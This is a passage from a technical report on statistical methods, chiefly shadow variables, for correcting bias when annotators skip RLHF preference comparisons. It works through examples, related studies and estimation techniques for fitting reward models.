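This works because Z is related to strength, the same relationship that caused the problem when the developer recorded only the preferred side. In this example, 74% of the recorded strong preferences and 44% of the slight ones have Z = 1. If the percentages were equal, the two equations would contain the same information. The assumption also rules out cases where annotators are reluctant to endorse one side, because they would skip preferences for that side more often than equally strong preferences for the other.

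These weights are very different from the ones developers already use with graded labels. Afsharrad and colleagues describe a method that gives labels of "much better", "better" and "slightly better" weights of 3, 2 and 1 in training. In the worked example, giving strong preferences a weight of 3 and slight ones a weight of 1 would raise A's weighted share of the recorded votes from 65% to 74%. The method was designed to make models learn more from clear differences, not to correct for skips. In tests by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (*HelpSteer2-Preference*, 2024), it improved accuracy on a benchmark from 91.5% to 92.7%.

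As with a yes-or-no label, every response probability must be above zero, so the data must include answers from some people with weak preferences. If everyone whose preference is weaker than some threshold skips, the columns for slight preferences are empty. Shan and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the response probability always stays above some positive number.

The HelpSteer2 data suggest annotators do record weak preferences when the rating scale includes them. Annotators chose among six grades, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with no option for a tie. They could also say neither response was valid. The overall verdict was "slightly better" for about 33% of tasks. But annotators skipped some tasks they felt unable to rate, and the published figures don't show how many of those would have been slight preferences.

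The overall verdicts would not suit the repair anyway, because the developers averaged the three most similar grades for each task and rounded the result. Whether annotators skip depends on their own preferences, so the repair would require each annotator's grades and a record of who skipped.

Even an individual grade is an imperfect measure of how strongly an annotator prefers a response. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same six grades with annotators from two vendors. One vendor's annotators most often chose grades around "better" for either side, while the other vendor's grades clustered near the middle of the scale. The researchers suggest that the vendors may have trained annotators differently, or that the second vendor's prompts may have been easier. If the vendors' annotators use the scale differently, "slightly better" can mean different strengths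 of preference, and the developer should at least include the vendor in X.

Random errors in the grades can make exclusion fail again. Suppose a fifth of the people in the worked example would report the right side but the wrong strength. Among people who would say they slightly prefer A, 66% of those with Z = 1 answer, compared with 42% of those with Z = 0. The two equations then give skip odds of −0.63 for strong preferences, which is impossible because odds can't be negative. The estimated share for A happens to stay at 50% because the errors are equally common on both sides, but a developer who saw the negative odds would have good reason to distrust the estimate.

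## Which RLHF records could serve as shadow variables

RLHF projects already record many things that might predict a missing label, such as who the annotator was, how long each response is and which response an AI judge chose. Nobody appears to have tested any of them as a shadow variable on real preference labels with real skips. The case for or against each one therefore rests on how annotators work and on evidence from customer ratings, medical records and bank loans.

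### What the text already determines

When X is the full text of the prompt and both responses, no feature of that text can be relevant, so a shadow variable must carry information from outside it.

| Record | Can it predict the label when X is the full text? |
|---|---|
| Length of the responses | No |
| Which model wrote each response | No, unless the annotator sees the model's name |
| AI judge's score | No, unless the judge knows something about the annotator |
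| Second rater's label | Only if the raters have something in common, such as their background |
| Annotator's region, expertise or past votes | Yes |
| Order of the responses on the screen | Yes, if annotators favour one position |
| Response time | Yes, if one side's supporters feel more strongly |
| User's next message | Yes |

The entry for the second rater may be surprising, but given the text X, one stranger's label doesn't help predict another's. The two labels are like tosses of the same biased coin. Seeing one toss helps predict the other only if the bias is unknown, and here X determines the bias.

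If X is only a summary, such as the topic, the first four records can all become relevant. But details the summary leaves out can also make people skip. In an invented example, a thousand comparisons concern recipes, and Z is 1 in the half where the first response is longer and 0 in the rest. Annotators prefer the first response in 70% of comparisons where Z = 1 and 40% where Z = 0, so its true share is 55%. They skip 40% of comparisons when Z = 1 and 30% when Z = 0, whichever response they prefer.

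| Method | Share preferring the first response |
|---|---|
| Truth | 55% |
| Complete-case analysis | 54% |
| Length as an ordinary covariate | 55% |
| Length as a shadow variable | 67% |

A ten-point difference in skip rates is enough to make the shadow estimate 12 points too high. Long pairs take more effort to read, so developers have good reason to expect such a difference. Length therefore belongs in X.

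The same goes for the source model, though less obviously. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes showing users two responses from different models, because attentive users will choose the stronger model's response more often. Users don't see which model wrote which response, so the source can affect skips only through the text, but it can do so in many ways. For example, a weaker model may ramble or repeat itself, and two evenly matched models may produce more close calls than a strong and a weak one.

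### Who the annotator is

Records about annotators are among the few that can be relevant even when X is the full text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists culture, expertise, fatigue and demographics among the things that affect people's judgements. Its example is a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long.

Some public datasets include such facts. The documentation for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) has sections on participants' demographics, where they live, how familiar they are with language models and which qualities they prefer in a response, which shows that developers can collect candidates for Z. But none of its headings concerns skipped ratings, so PRISM has no obvious record of R to test those candidates on.

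An annotator's personal trait usually has to be combined with a feature of the response pair. A preference for short answers helps predict whether someone will choose the first response only if we know which response is shorter. A developer with many annotators per pair could analyse each pair separately. With only one or two, the developer has to pool the pairs and, for example, set the shadow variable Z to 1 when the first response suits the annotator's stated taste.

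Region is most plausible as a shadow variable for uncontroversial subjects. People from different places may prefer different recipes but be equally willing to say so. On a political question, people in one country may hold the same view as people elsewhere but have more to fear from expressing it, so region would affect skips even among people with the same preference. Labels on political questions are also more likely to be missing not at random, so developers have more need of a shadow variable there.

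Expertise is a poor candidate because experts find hard pairs easier to judge. In the earlier medical example, nurses answered far more often than other annotators, whichever response they preferred. Using medical training as the shadow variable in that example gives skip odds of −0.24 for people who prefer the correct answer. Odds can't be negative, so an analyst would notice the mistake, but it might go undetected if the response rates differed less.

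Past votes are better evidence of an annotator's taste than region is. If an annotator chose the shorter response in 80% of earlier pairs, they will probably favor shorter responses again. But the history contains only the votes the annotator was willing to cast. Someone who skips whenever they prefer the ruder response will appear to dislike rudeness. New annotators also have no history to use.

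Past votes also reflect how carefully someone reads. Cai and Li model this with an attentiveness level η between 0 and 1. If the stronger model deserves to win a share μ of comparisons, a user chooses it with probability

1/2 + η (μ − 1/2).

A user with η = 0 labels at random. If careless users also skip more often, how often a user has chosen the stronger model will predict both labels and skips, so attentiveness belongs in X. Measuring attentiveness requires some outside information. Cai and Li point out that a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or mostly guessing, with η = 0.2 and μ = 1. They suggest having experts label a few tens of comparisons to estimate μ.

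Attentiveness can change during a session too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* considers that a person's labels may shift with their state while they work. A tired annotator might start to favour shorter responses and also skip more. Minutes since the session began would then predict the label but fail exclusion.

This leaves tastes that annotators state before they start work, like those in the dark humour questionnaire from the joke example. These tastes relate fairly directly to the label and have no obvious connection to willingness to answer. They still fail exclusion if people skip comparisons when their preference is weak and those who report a taste also feel it more strongly.

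### A second rater's label

A second rater seems to play the same role as the parent in the Connecticut study. If the second rater can also skip, Z will be missing for some comparisons, probably the same difficult ones. Suppose the developer prevents this by removing the skip button for second raters. In an invented example, X is the topic and the thousand comparisons fall into three kinds.

| | First response clearly better | Close | Second response clearly better |
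|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 400 | 500 | 100 |
| Raters who prefer the first response | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Chance that the first rater answers | 90% | 50% | 90% |

For any given pair, the first rater's chance of answering doesn't depend on which response they prefer. Across all pairs, 62% of raters prefer the first response. Complete-case analysis estimates this share at 65%, and using the second rater's label as a shadow variable gives 56%, which is further from the truth. The second rater's label fails the exclusion condition because two raters who agree have probably seen a clear pair, and the first rater answers clear pairs more often.

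The second raters' own labels give exactly 62%. If these raters come from the same population as the first raters and label everything, the developer can train on their labels and doesn't need a shadow variable.

Using second raters' labels as a shadow variable makes more sense when those raters are cheaper and have different tastes or knowledge. A developer might want doctors' preferences but have labels from the general public for every comparison. The public's labels would predict the doctors' labels but could not replace them. However, the questions that confuse the public may also be the ones that doctors skip, in which case exclusion fails again.

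Earlier ratings of single responses have a similar problem. In the HelpSteer2 data, annotators scored each response for helpfulness before the developers collected preferences. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in these scores and the preference, so relevance would be very strong. When the two scores were equal, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, so these close pairs often have a label worth recovering. But if annotators avoid close pairs, equal scores would also predict a skip.

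### Presentation order

A computer can randomize which response appears first. The order is then unrelated to the annotator's character and to everything in the text, which no other record can guarantee. Randomization rules out many ways the exclusion condition could fail, but the order hardly affects which response annotators choose.

In HelpSteer2, annotators preferred the response in one position 5.1% more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may be more impressed by whichever response they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the responses in that position. Only the first explanation would make order relevant. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual comparison of human and AI evaluators, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the responses swapped. Its human evaluators gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average.

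Even if position caused the whole 5.1%, it would be a very weak signal. If Z is 1 when a given response appears last, the share with Z = 1 would be about 52.5% among people who prefer that response and 47.5% among people who prefer the other. In the noisy-test formula, an error of one percentage point would move the estimate by about 20 points.

Random assignment doesn't guarantee exclusion either. Order probably matters most to people who are nearly indifferent, and they may also be the most likely to skip. The order could also affect skips directly, for example if annotators give up when the first response they read is very long. Most developers also regard position effects as errors. A person whose choice depends on the order has a different label for each order, so the developer would have to decide which one to recover.

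### Response time

Response time is easy to record. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) interprets it with the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence at an average rate v, the difference in value between the two responses, and chooses when the total reaches b in favour of either response. The choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward gap of 2bv.

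Stronger preferences lead to faster answers. The following values are for b = 1, with time in the model's own units.

| Difference in value, v | Chance of choosing the better response | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |

For a person with a fixed v, response time and choice are independent, so response time measures how strong a preference is but not which response the person prefers. It can still predict the label across a group if supporters of one response feel more strongly than supporters of the other. But people skip close comparisons because their preferences are weak, so response time is also related to skipping and fails the exclusion condition.

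Skipped comparisons also have no response time in the required sense. The developer can record how long an annotator looked at a pair before skipping it, but that is the time taken to give up, not to answer. A two-second skip and a two-second answer may happen for opposite reasons.

Response time is better used as part of the label, like a grade of "slightly better" or "much better". It then describes only recorded preferences, and a separate shadow variable would have to supply the information about the skipped ones. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times in this way to learn how large reward gaps are. Because times also depend on how fast each annotator works and how complex the task is, it compares them only within groups, such as the answers of a single annotator.

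Real data on response times are scarce. Kaufmann and colleagues used simulated response times, and in their language experiments they measured preference strength by how much annotators agreed. Echenique and colleagues report that standard preference datasets don't yet include response times.

### What the user does next

Someone who declines to compare two answers often continues the conversation, and their next message may show what they thought. Wei, Qu and Miao develop a similar idea for reinforcement learning records with missing rewards in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*. For example, a patient who feels worse may not fill in a health questionnaire, but the hospital still records later blood tests. An earlier method by Wang and colleagues required an analyst to find a separate shadow variable, whereas this one uses the next state, which is already in the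 records.

Wei, Qu and Miao assume that, given the current state, action and reward, whether the reward is recorded is independent of later states and rewards. The next state therefore satisfies exclusion, but it must also satisfy completeness. Their method uses the recorded rewards to find a function of the current state, the action and the next state whose average equals the reward. It then fills in missing rewards with this function, just as the joke example filled in missing labels with 1.4 and −0.6.

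The researchers tested the method on hospital records of 13,943 patients with sepsis, each followed for ten four-hour periods. The records contained every reward, so they removed between 20% and 80% of the rewards in a way that depended on the rewards' values. At every level of missingness, their method had the smallest bias of those compared.

This was an easy case for a shadow variable because the current and next states together determined the missing reward exactly. The reward was the fall in an organ failure score from one period to the next, and each patient's state included that score. A user's next message is a much less reliable guide to a preference.

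The assumption about later states is also harder to defend in a chat. Cai and Li describe ChatGPT's comparison mode, which occasionally shows a user two responses and asks which is better. If the conversation then continues from the chosen response, voting changes what the user replies to, so the next message would differ between voters and skippers with the same preference, which violates exclusion.

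A developer could avoid this by picking one of the two responses at random and continuing the conversation from it, whether or not the user votes. The user's thanks, complaint or request to try again would then be a reaction to a known response. But users might be irritated to vote for one response and get the other, and their irritation would affect their next message.

Other causes of skipping would remain. For example, a user in a hurry is more likely both to skip the comparison and to leave without replying. Wei, Qu and Miao acknowledge that unrecorded factors of this kind could bias their estimates. The method is also of little use for paid annotators, who usually move on to an unrelated task.

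### Why lenders found no shadow variable

Lenders have looked for shadow variables too, because they see repayment only for the applicants they accept. Suppose a lender uses applicants' recorded characteristics to compute a score that predicts repayment as well as possible, and applicants with higher scores are more likely to be accepted. Bücker proved that a characteristic can then satisfy exclusion only if the score does not depend on it.

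The proof takes three steps.

1. Given the other characteristics, a characteristic can affect acceptance only through the score.
2. Because the chance of acceptance always rises with the score, any change in the score changes that chance. Exclusion requires the chance to stay the same, so the score can't depend on the characteristic.
3. The lender chose the best score available. If that score ignores the characteristic, using it would not have improved the prediction.

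A characteristic that helps the score predict repayment therefore always fails exclusion. Partly hiding it from the score doesn't solve the problem. In a simulation, Bücker gradually moved a characteristic's effect on repayment into a form the score couldn't use. Relevance was always about 1.3 times as large as the violation of exclusion for the form the score could use, and hundreds of times as large or more for the hidden form.

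Bücker also screened the characteristics in two sets of loan records by measuring how well each one predicted repayment among accepted applicants and acceptance among all applicants.

| | German bank | Lending Club, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 9,780 | 1,839,397 |
| Accepted | 4,000 | 223,102 |
| Defaults among those accepted | 169 | 41,161 |
| Characteristics screened | 13 | 6 |
| Usable shadow variables found | 0 | 0 |

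The original analysis of the German data used months at the current address as its shadow variable because this was least related to acceptance. It was also almost unrelated to repayment, with a relevance statistic of 0.33 against a recommended minimum of 10. Four of the characteristics in the bank's data passed the exclusion test, but none had a relevance statistic above 3.0. Only the credit bureau score exceeded 10, and it was the third-strongest predictor of acceptance. At Lending Club, a loan marketplace, all six characteristics failed the exclusion test. The credit score was the best predictor of repayment, but it predicted acceptance about five times as strongly as it predicted repayment.

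An RLHF developer could easily repeat the mistake with the address by searching the records for the variables least related to skips, which tend to be unrelated to the labels too. A good shadow variable is usually related to skips overall, because it predicts the label and the label affects skipping.

For the same reason, the screens are weaker evidence than they seem. They could not hold repayment fixed when predicting acceptance, since nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Even a valid shadow variable would therefore appear to predict acceptance. Bücker confirmed this in a simulation where exclusion held exactly but the screen still found a strong association. The theorem and the low relevance of most characteristics are stronger evidence than the failed tests of exclusion.

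Bücker suggests three places where a valid shadow variable might remain.

- A form the score can't use. If repayment depends on the square of a characteristic and the score is linear, the square can predict repayment without affecting acceptance.
- A different outcome. The score may predict default within a fixed period when the analyst cares about something else.
- A different population. The lender fitted the score to past customers, so it may ignore something that matters among current applicants.

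The theorem applies most directly to RLHF when a developer uses an existing reward model to decide which responses to send for rating. If high-scoring responses are more likely to be sent, features that the model uses can't be shadow variables. But keeping the scores is a simpler solution. Given the score, whether a response was sent is independent of its rating, so the labels are missing at random.

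An annotator who skips to avoid an awkward verdict already knows which response they prefer, whereas a lender doesn't know who will repay and has to rely on characteristics that predict repayment. The annotator's preference affects the skip directly, so a variable that predicts the preference, such as answers to the dark-humour questionnaire, can still satisfy exclusion.

The second difference is that lenders reject people at one end of the scale, whereas annotators skip when their preference is weak, which puts the skips in the middle. The proof then fails at its second step, because a characteristic could move the predicted preference from one side of the middle to the other without changing its distance from it.

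However, this doesn't produce a valid shadow variable. Annotators decide whether to skip based on how strongly they feel, not on a prediction, and skips that depend on strength of preference usually violate the exclusion condition when the label records only which response was preferred.

### Questions for an AI judge

An AI judge, a language model used to compare or score responses, can judge every comparison, including those that annotators skipped. In PARIKSHA, when human annotators had found made-up information in both responses, the AI evaluator picked a winner in 87% of cases, compared with 53% for people.

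An AI judge's label for every pair can serve as a shadow variable only if its errors are unrelated to which pairs people skip. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that the order of two responses is most likely to affect an AI judge's label when the responses are similar in quality. People may also skip those pairs. The judge's label would then be more accurate for pairs people answer than for pairs they skip, which would violate the exclusion condition.

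The effect of order can be large, though it varies between judges. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs each, in both orders. When the judges had to choose, swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of their verdicts. PARIKSHA's evaluator was more than 90% consistent. A developer can ask for a verdict in each order and combine the two, but a split verdict then marks the pair as close, and annotators are more likely to skip close pairs.

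Asking the judge a different question may help. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, by Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, divides the information in a text into what might affect whether someone responds, what bears only on the outcome, and everything else. The first part goes into X, and the AI's measurement should capture only the second. For a comparison of two recipes, X might include length, topic and difficulty, and the judge might check whether each recipe leaves out an ingredient.

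They tried this on 3,300 customer-service conversations from JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. Independent annotators had rated every conversation from 1 to 5. The prompts asked an AI to judge from the point of view of a particular customer, a typical customer or a service auditor. From each point of view, it gave an overall rating and separate scores for how far the customer had reached their goal and how well the system had handled the request. Three more prompts asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether the problem was solved.

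No ratings were missing, so the researchers simulated the missingness. For each conversation, they drew a random personality profile and asked a language model to play a person with that profile and estimate their chance of leaving a rating. They used three models for this and three to answer the prompts.

All 12 prompts produced relevant measurements, whose average rank correlations with the true rating ranged from 0.29 to 0.39. To check exclusion, the researchers compared conversations with the same true rating and calculated how much the chance of a response varied with the AI's measurement. The average gap was below 4.5 percentage points for every prompt.

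The results showed a trade-off between relevance and exclusion. Prompts that included the customer's personality could predict the rating better, but were more likely to pick up traits that affected the customer's chance of responding. Impersonal, factual prompts gave the best balance, especially the yes-or-no questions and the prompt asking an auditor to judge whether the customer had reached their goal. For preference labels, this suggests asking a judge whether a response contains an error rather than which response a particular annotator would like.

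A gap of 4.5 points matters. In the recipe example, the correlation between length and label is 0.30, close to the lower end of the range for these prompts. If annotators skipped 37% of comparisons with Z = 1 and 32.5% of the others, the shadow estimate would be 60%, when the true value is 55% and complete-case analysis would give 54%. The researchers' own test rejected exclusion in about a quarter of the combinations of prompt and models, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong therefore treat exclusion as approximate and provide a way to calculate how much the results change when it fails.

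The simulated skipping also favored impersonal prompts. The researchers assigned personalities at random, so a conversation could not reveal the traits of the person deciding whether to rate it. In real conversations, an impatient customer might write short, angry messages and then leave without rating the conversation. An auditor's score based on those messages could reflect the customer's impatience even if the prompt never mentioned the customer.

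## Fitting a reward model with a shadow variable

In the dark humour example, every annotator saw the same pair of jokes, so two equations were enough. A real preference dataset has thousands of different pairs, most of them judged by only one or two people, so the developer has to estimate how skips, labels and Z depend on the text. Statisticians have at least five methods for this. All five assume that Z is a valid shadow variable, but they differ in what they model and what they leave unspecified. No published work appears to have used any of them to fit a reward model to real preference labels, so this report derives how they apply to reward models and illustrates them with the two jokes.

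Most of these methods were designed to estimate a mean, such as the share of people who prefer the cruel joke. They carry over because fitting a reward model means minimising an average loss. Let L₁ = −log p be the loss when the label is 1 and L₀ = −log(1 − p) the loss when it is 0. The loss for one comparison is then

Y L₁ + (1 − Y) L₀.

This is linear in Y, so a developer can replace a missing Y with any number that has the right average. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen similarly note that their estimators work for any quantity that solves an equation setting an average to zero. The parameters of a reward model solve such an equation, because the average gradient of the loss is zero at the minimum.

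### Weighting the answered comparisons

Inverse weighting counts each answered comparison 1/π times, where π is the response probability for that label and text. If π is right, the weighted answers represent everyone. To estimate π, the developer looks for values that make the average of

(R / π(Y, X) − 1) h(X, Z)

equal to zero for several chosen functions h. Each function is a feature on which the weighted answers must match the full set of comparisons, as in survey weighting. For the jokes, the weights are again 2.5 for the cruel joke and 1.25 for the mild one.

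With many different pairs, π needs a formula. Miao and colleagues split it into the baseline response probability, which applies to people with Y = 0, and the odds ratio, which is the skip odds for Y = 1 divided by the skip odds for Y = 0. For the jokes, the odds ratio is 1.5 / 0.25 = 6. If it were 1 for every pair, labels would be missing at random.

A constant odds ratio makes little sense for preference labels, because which response comes first is arbitrary. If annotators avoid endorsing rude responses, a better formula is

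log odds ratio = γ × (rudeness of the first response − rudeness of the second).

Swapping the responses then reverses the sign, as it should. Inverse weighting is consistent, meaning that its estimates approach the true values as data accumulate, only if the formulas for both the odds ratio and the baseline response probability are correct.

### Predicting the skipped labels

Outcome regression uses the answered comparisons to estimate the distribution among the skipped ones. The developer first models how Z and the label are jointly distributed among the answered comparisons, then multiplies the Y = 1 part of that distribution by the odds ratio and rescales the result.

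| | Answered | After multiplying by 6 | Rescaled to 400 skips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys dark humour, prefers the cruel joke | 160 | 960 | 240 |
| Enjoys dark humour, prefers the mild joke | 120 | 120 | 30 |
| Does not, prefers the cruel joke | 40 | 240 | 60 |
| Does not, prefers the mild joke | 280 | 280 | 70 |

The developer finds the odds ratio of 6 by trying different values. A ratio of 3 would give 240 fans of dark humour among the people who skipped, but the records list 270, and only a ratio of 6 gives that number.

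The developer can fit a reward model by giving each skipped comparison a fractional label. Of the 270 fans who skipped, 240 prefer the cruel joke, so each of their comparisons gets a label of 0.89 and a loss of 0.89 L₁ + 0.11 L₀. For everyone else who skipped, the label is 60/130, or 0.46.

This method requires the right odds ratio and the right model of Z and the label among answered comparisons, but not the baseline response probability. The developer can check that model against recorded data, which is an advantage over a formula for π.

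### Combining the two

Doubly robust estimation uses both the weights and the predictions. Let m be the predicted average label among people who skipped, given the text, and let w = 1/π. The estimate is the average over all comparisons of

m + R w (Y − m).

For the jokes, m is 0.75. The first term adds up to 750 and the second to −250, which leaves 500 people who prefer the cruel joke. The second term removes the error if the predictions are wrong but the weights are right, and it still has the correct average if the baseline response probability is wrong but the predictions are right.

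The table shows what happens when some inputs are wrong. The errors are set by hand because, with only one pair of jokes, the fitting would correct them. The wrong baseline puts the response probability for people who prefer the mild joke at 91% instead of 80%. The wrong model of the answers puts the share who prefer the cruel joke at 20% instead of 33%, and the wrong odds ratio is 3 instead of 6.

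| What is wrong | Inverse weighting | Outcome regression | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Baseline response probability | 42% | 50% | 50% |
| Model of the answers | 50% | 44% | 50% |
| Both of these | 42% | 44% | 46% |
| Odds ratio | 41% | 44% | 44% |

The doubly robust method needs the odds ratio and at least one of the other two parts to be right. The name "doubly robust" slightly overstates the protection, since the method has none against a wrong odds ratio.

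Miao and colleagues tested the three methods on simulated data with a continuous outcome, 40% to 45% of which was missing. They used the correct form of the odds ratio in every simulation. When the baseline response model was wrong, the 95% confidence intervals from inverse weighting contained the true mean in 75% of simulations with 500 cases and 36% with 1,500. Coverage fell with more data because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate. When the outcome model was wrong, coverage for outcome regression was 30% with 500 cases and 1% with 1,500. Coverage for the doubly robust method stayed close to 95% when only one of these models was wrong, but fell to 76% and 44% when both were.

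Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen offer a test for each of the two replaceable parts, in which the developer adds a parameter that should be close to zero if the part is right. They warn that these tests miss some errors. For the odds ratio, they suggest using a flexible formula or information about why data are missing. An RLHF developer could collect that information by asking annotators why they skipped.

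When labels are missing at random, the odds ratio is known to be 1. Earlier doubly robust methods relied on this, including the debiased rankings of Frauen and colleagues.

### Leaving the skips unmodelled

If the developer has no good idea how skips depend on the label, pseudo-likelihood avoids the question. By exclusion, people with the same label have the same distribution of Z whether they answered or not. The developer therefore fits a model to the probability of Z given the label, instead of the label given Z:

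P(z | y) = P(y | z) P(z) / Σ P(y | z′) P(z′),

where the sum runs over all values z′ of the shadow variable. The response probability does not appear. The records give P(z) for everyone, and the developer chooses P(y | z) to fit the answers. For the jokes, the best fit is that 73% of dark-humour fans and 22% of other annotators prefer the cruel joke. Averaging over the two groups gives 50%.

With many pairs, every probability is conditional on the text. The method then needs the right formula for how labels depend on the text and Z, and a good estimate of the distribution of Z given the text. Miao and colleagues credit Zhao and Shao with developing the method for generalised linear models, which include logistic regression. A Bradley–Terry version would need a separate reward gap for each value of Z, and the developer would have to average the resulting probabilities to get a reward model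 for everyone.

*A Versatile Estimation Procedure without Estimating the Nonignorable Missingness Mechanism* takes a related approach. The analyst guesses a formula for π and builds the estimating equations from it so that a wrong guess does not bias the result. The formula for the label must still be right. The procedure must also solve an extra equation for every parameter of that formula, which would take a lot of computation for a neural network with billions of parameters.

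### Replacing the missing loss with a function of Z

Li and colleagues' method doesn't need a formula for π or the label. In the joke example, it fills in a missing label with 1.4 for fans of dark humour and −0.6 for everyone else. To fit a reward model, the developer needs a function of X and Z that averages to the loss rather than to the label.

Let f₁ be the share of answered comparisons with Z = 1 among those with Y = 1, and f₀ the share among those with Y = 0, both given the text. Li and colleagues' formula for binary variables then gives these losses for a skipped comparison:

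- if Z = 1, [ (1 − f₀) L₁ − (1 − f₁) L₀ ] / (f₁ − f₀)
- if Z = 0, [ f₁ L₀ − f₀ L₁ ] / (f₁ − f₀).

For the jokes, f₁ = 0.8 and f₀ = 0.3.

| Comparison | Number | Factor on L₁ | Factor on L₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered, prefers the cruel joke | 200 | 1 | 0 |
| Answered, prefers the mild joke | 400 | 0 | 1 |
| Skipped, Z = 1 | 270 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Skipped, Z = 0 | 130 | −0.6 | 1.6 |

Adding up the columns gives 500 L₁ + 500 L₀, exactly the loss the developer would have had if nobody had skipped.

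In a real dataset, f₁ and f₀ change with the text. The developer could train a classifier on the answered comparisons to predict Z from the text and the label, and use it to estimate both shares. For some pairs, such as two recipes, a taste for dark humour barely predicts which one someone prefers, so the shares will be nearly equal and dividing by f₁ − f₀ becomes unstable. Bücker studied the resulting loss of precision, which also affects inverse weighting.

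If Z has more values than the label, many functions may have the right average. They all give the same answer with unlimited data. Li and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the smallest average square among the missing cases, which also discourages extreme factors. Their theory covers smooth functions of a few numerical covariates, not raw text. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* finds a similar function for missing rewards by solving a min-max problem. It uses one function to replace the rewards and another to find situations in which the replacements are wrong on average. Both functions could be neural networks, though training two networks against each other can be difficult.

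### Why negative factors cause trouble

A negative factor rewards the model for a bad prediction. For a skipped comparison with Z = 1, the term −0.4 L₀ falls without limit as the model becomes more certain that the annotator prefers the first response. Written in terms of the reward gap, the loss is

log(1 + exp(Δ)) − 1.4 Δ.

The loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, −2.0 at a gap of 5 and −4.0 at a gap of 10. An ordinary loss levels off near zero, but this one keeps falling by about 0.4 for every extra unit of gap. If Z = 0, the same happens in the other direction.

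The problem disappears when many comparisons share the same reward gap, because the fans of dark humour pull the gap up and the other annotators pull it down until the two balance. A linear reward model with few features usually avoids the problem this way. A neural network can often give every pair its own gap, particularly when prompts almost never repeat. It can then in effect learn Z as if it were the label, by pushing the gap towards plus infinity for each skipped pair with Z = 1 and towards minus infinity for each skipped pair with Z = 0.

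Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, found this failure in a related problem, training a classifier from positive and unlabelled examples. They started with a loss that is correct on average, but with very flexible models it went below zero on the training data and the classifier overfitted badly. They fixed this with a version of the loss that cannot go negative. *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries* (2026) reports negative losses in another setting where training uses only indirect evidence about labels.

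A developer could adapt the fix to preference labels. The sum of the L₁ terms for skipped comparisons estimates the loss on people who skipped but prefer the first response. That loss can't be negative, so if the estimate falls below zero during training, the developer can replace it with zero. The same applies to the L₀ terms. This improves stability but introduces some bias.

Switching to another of the five methods may not avoid the problem. Doubly robust estimation also produces labels outside the range from 0 to 1. In the joke example, it gives a recorded vote for the cruel joke a label of 1.38 and one for the mild joke a label of −0.19. Inverse weighting uses only positive weights, but they have little effect on a network that can fit every recorded label perfectly, because it will do so whatever the weights are. The fractional labels from outcome regression stay between 0 and 1, so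 they are probably the easiest to use with a neural network, if the developer trusts the odds ratio.

### The same loss in work on noisy labels

The corrected loss is already familiar to researchers who train reward models on unreliable labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, assume that feedback records a positive preference as negative with probability μ and a negative one as positive with probability ν. To undo the errors on average, they use these losses:

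- for a recorded 1, [ (1 − ν) L₁ − μ L₀ ] / (1 − μ − ν)
- for a recorded 0, [ (1 − μ) L₀ − ν L₁ ] / (1 − μ − ν).

With the questionnaire's error rates, μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.3, the two pairs of factors are again (1.4, −0.4) and (−0.6, 1.6). A shadow variable thus serves as a noisy label for comparisons whose preference label is missing.

The two methods learn the error rates from different data. Pan and colleagues need a small set of clean labels, for example from experts or repeated annotation. They choose error rates that make the corrected feedback resemble the clean set, so the clean labels should represent the whole dataset. Answered comparisons would not represent it if one side skips more. The shadow method can still use them, because exclusion makes Z's error rates the same among people who skipped as among people who answered. CleanRM also uses ratings of single responses rather than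 comparisons.

For comparisons, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived the special case in which both kinds of error have the same rate ε. The recorded preference gets a factor of (1 − ε) / (1 − 2ε) and the reversed one a factor of −ε / (1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.25, these are 1.5 and −0.5. They assume ε is known in their theory but tune it by cross-validation in practice.

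A loss that is correct on average does not guarantee good training. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this by reversing some preference labels and giving Chowdhury and colleagues' method the true error rate. Ordinary DPO on the damaged labels had an average win rate of 40.7% against a model trained on clean labels. The corrected loss raised this to 45.3%, about halfway to parity. A method that gives less weight to suspicious labels had win rates between 53% and 55%. That method has no obvious counterpart for skipped comparisons, but the result is a reason to expect less from the shadow loss than its algebra would suggest.

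The developer can also model the errors inside the likelihood, as *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) does with error rates that vary between examples. For the jokes, the chance that an annotator enjoys dark humour is 0.3 + 0.5p, where p is the chance of preferring the cruel joke. The developer can fit p to the questionnaire answers of all thousand annotators, using the recorded labels only to estimate the error rates, which again gives p = 0.50. For an annotator who enjoys dark humour, the loss now stays between 0.22 and 1.20 whatever the network predicts, so it can't diverge. But the developer loses some of the information in the labels and relies more on the Bradley–Terry model being right.

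### Learning from what users copy

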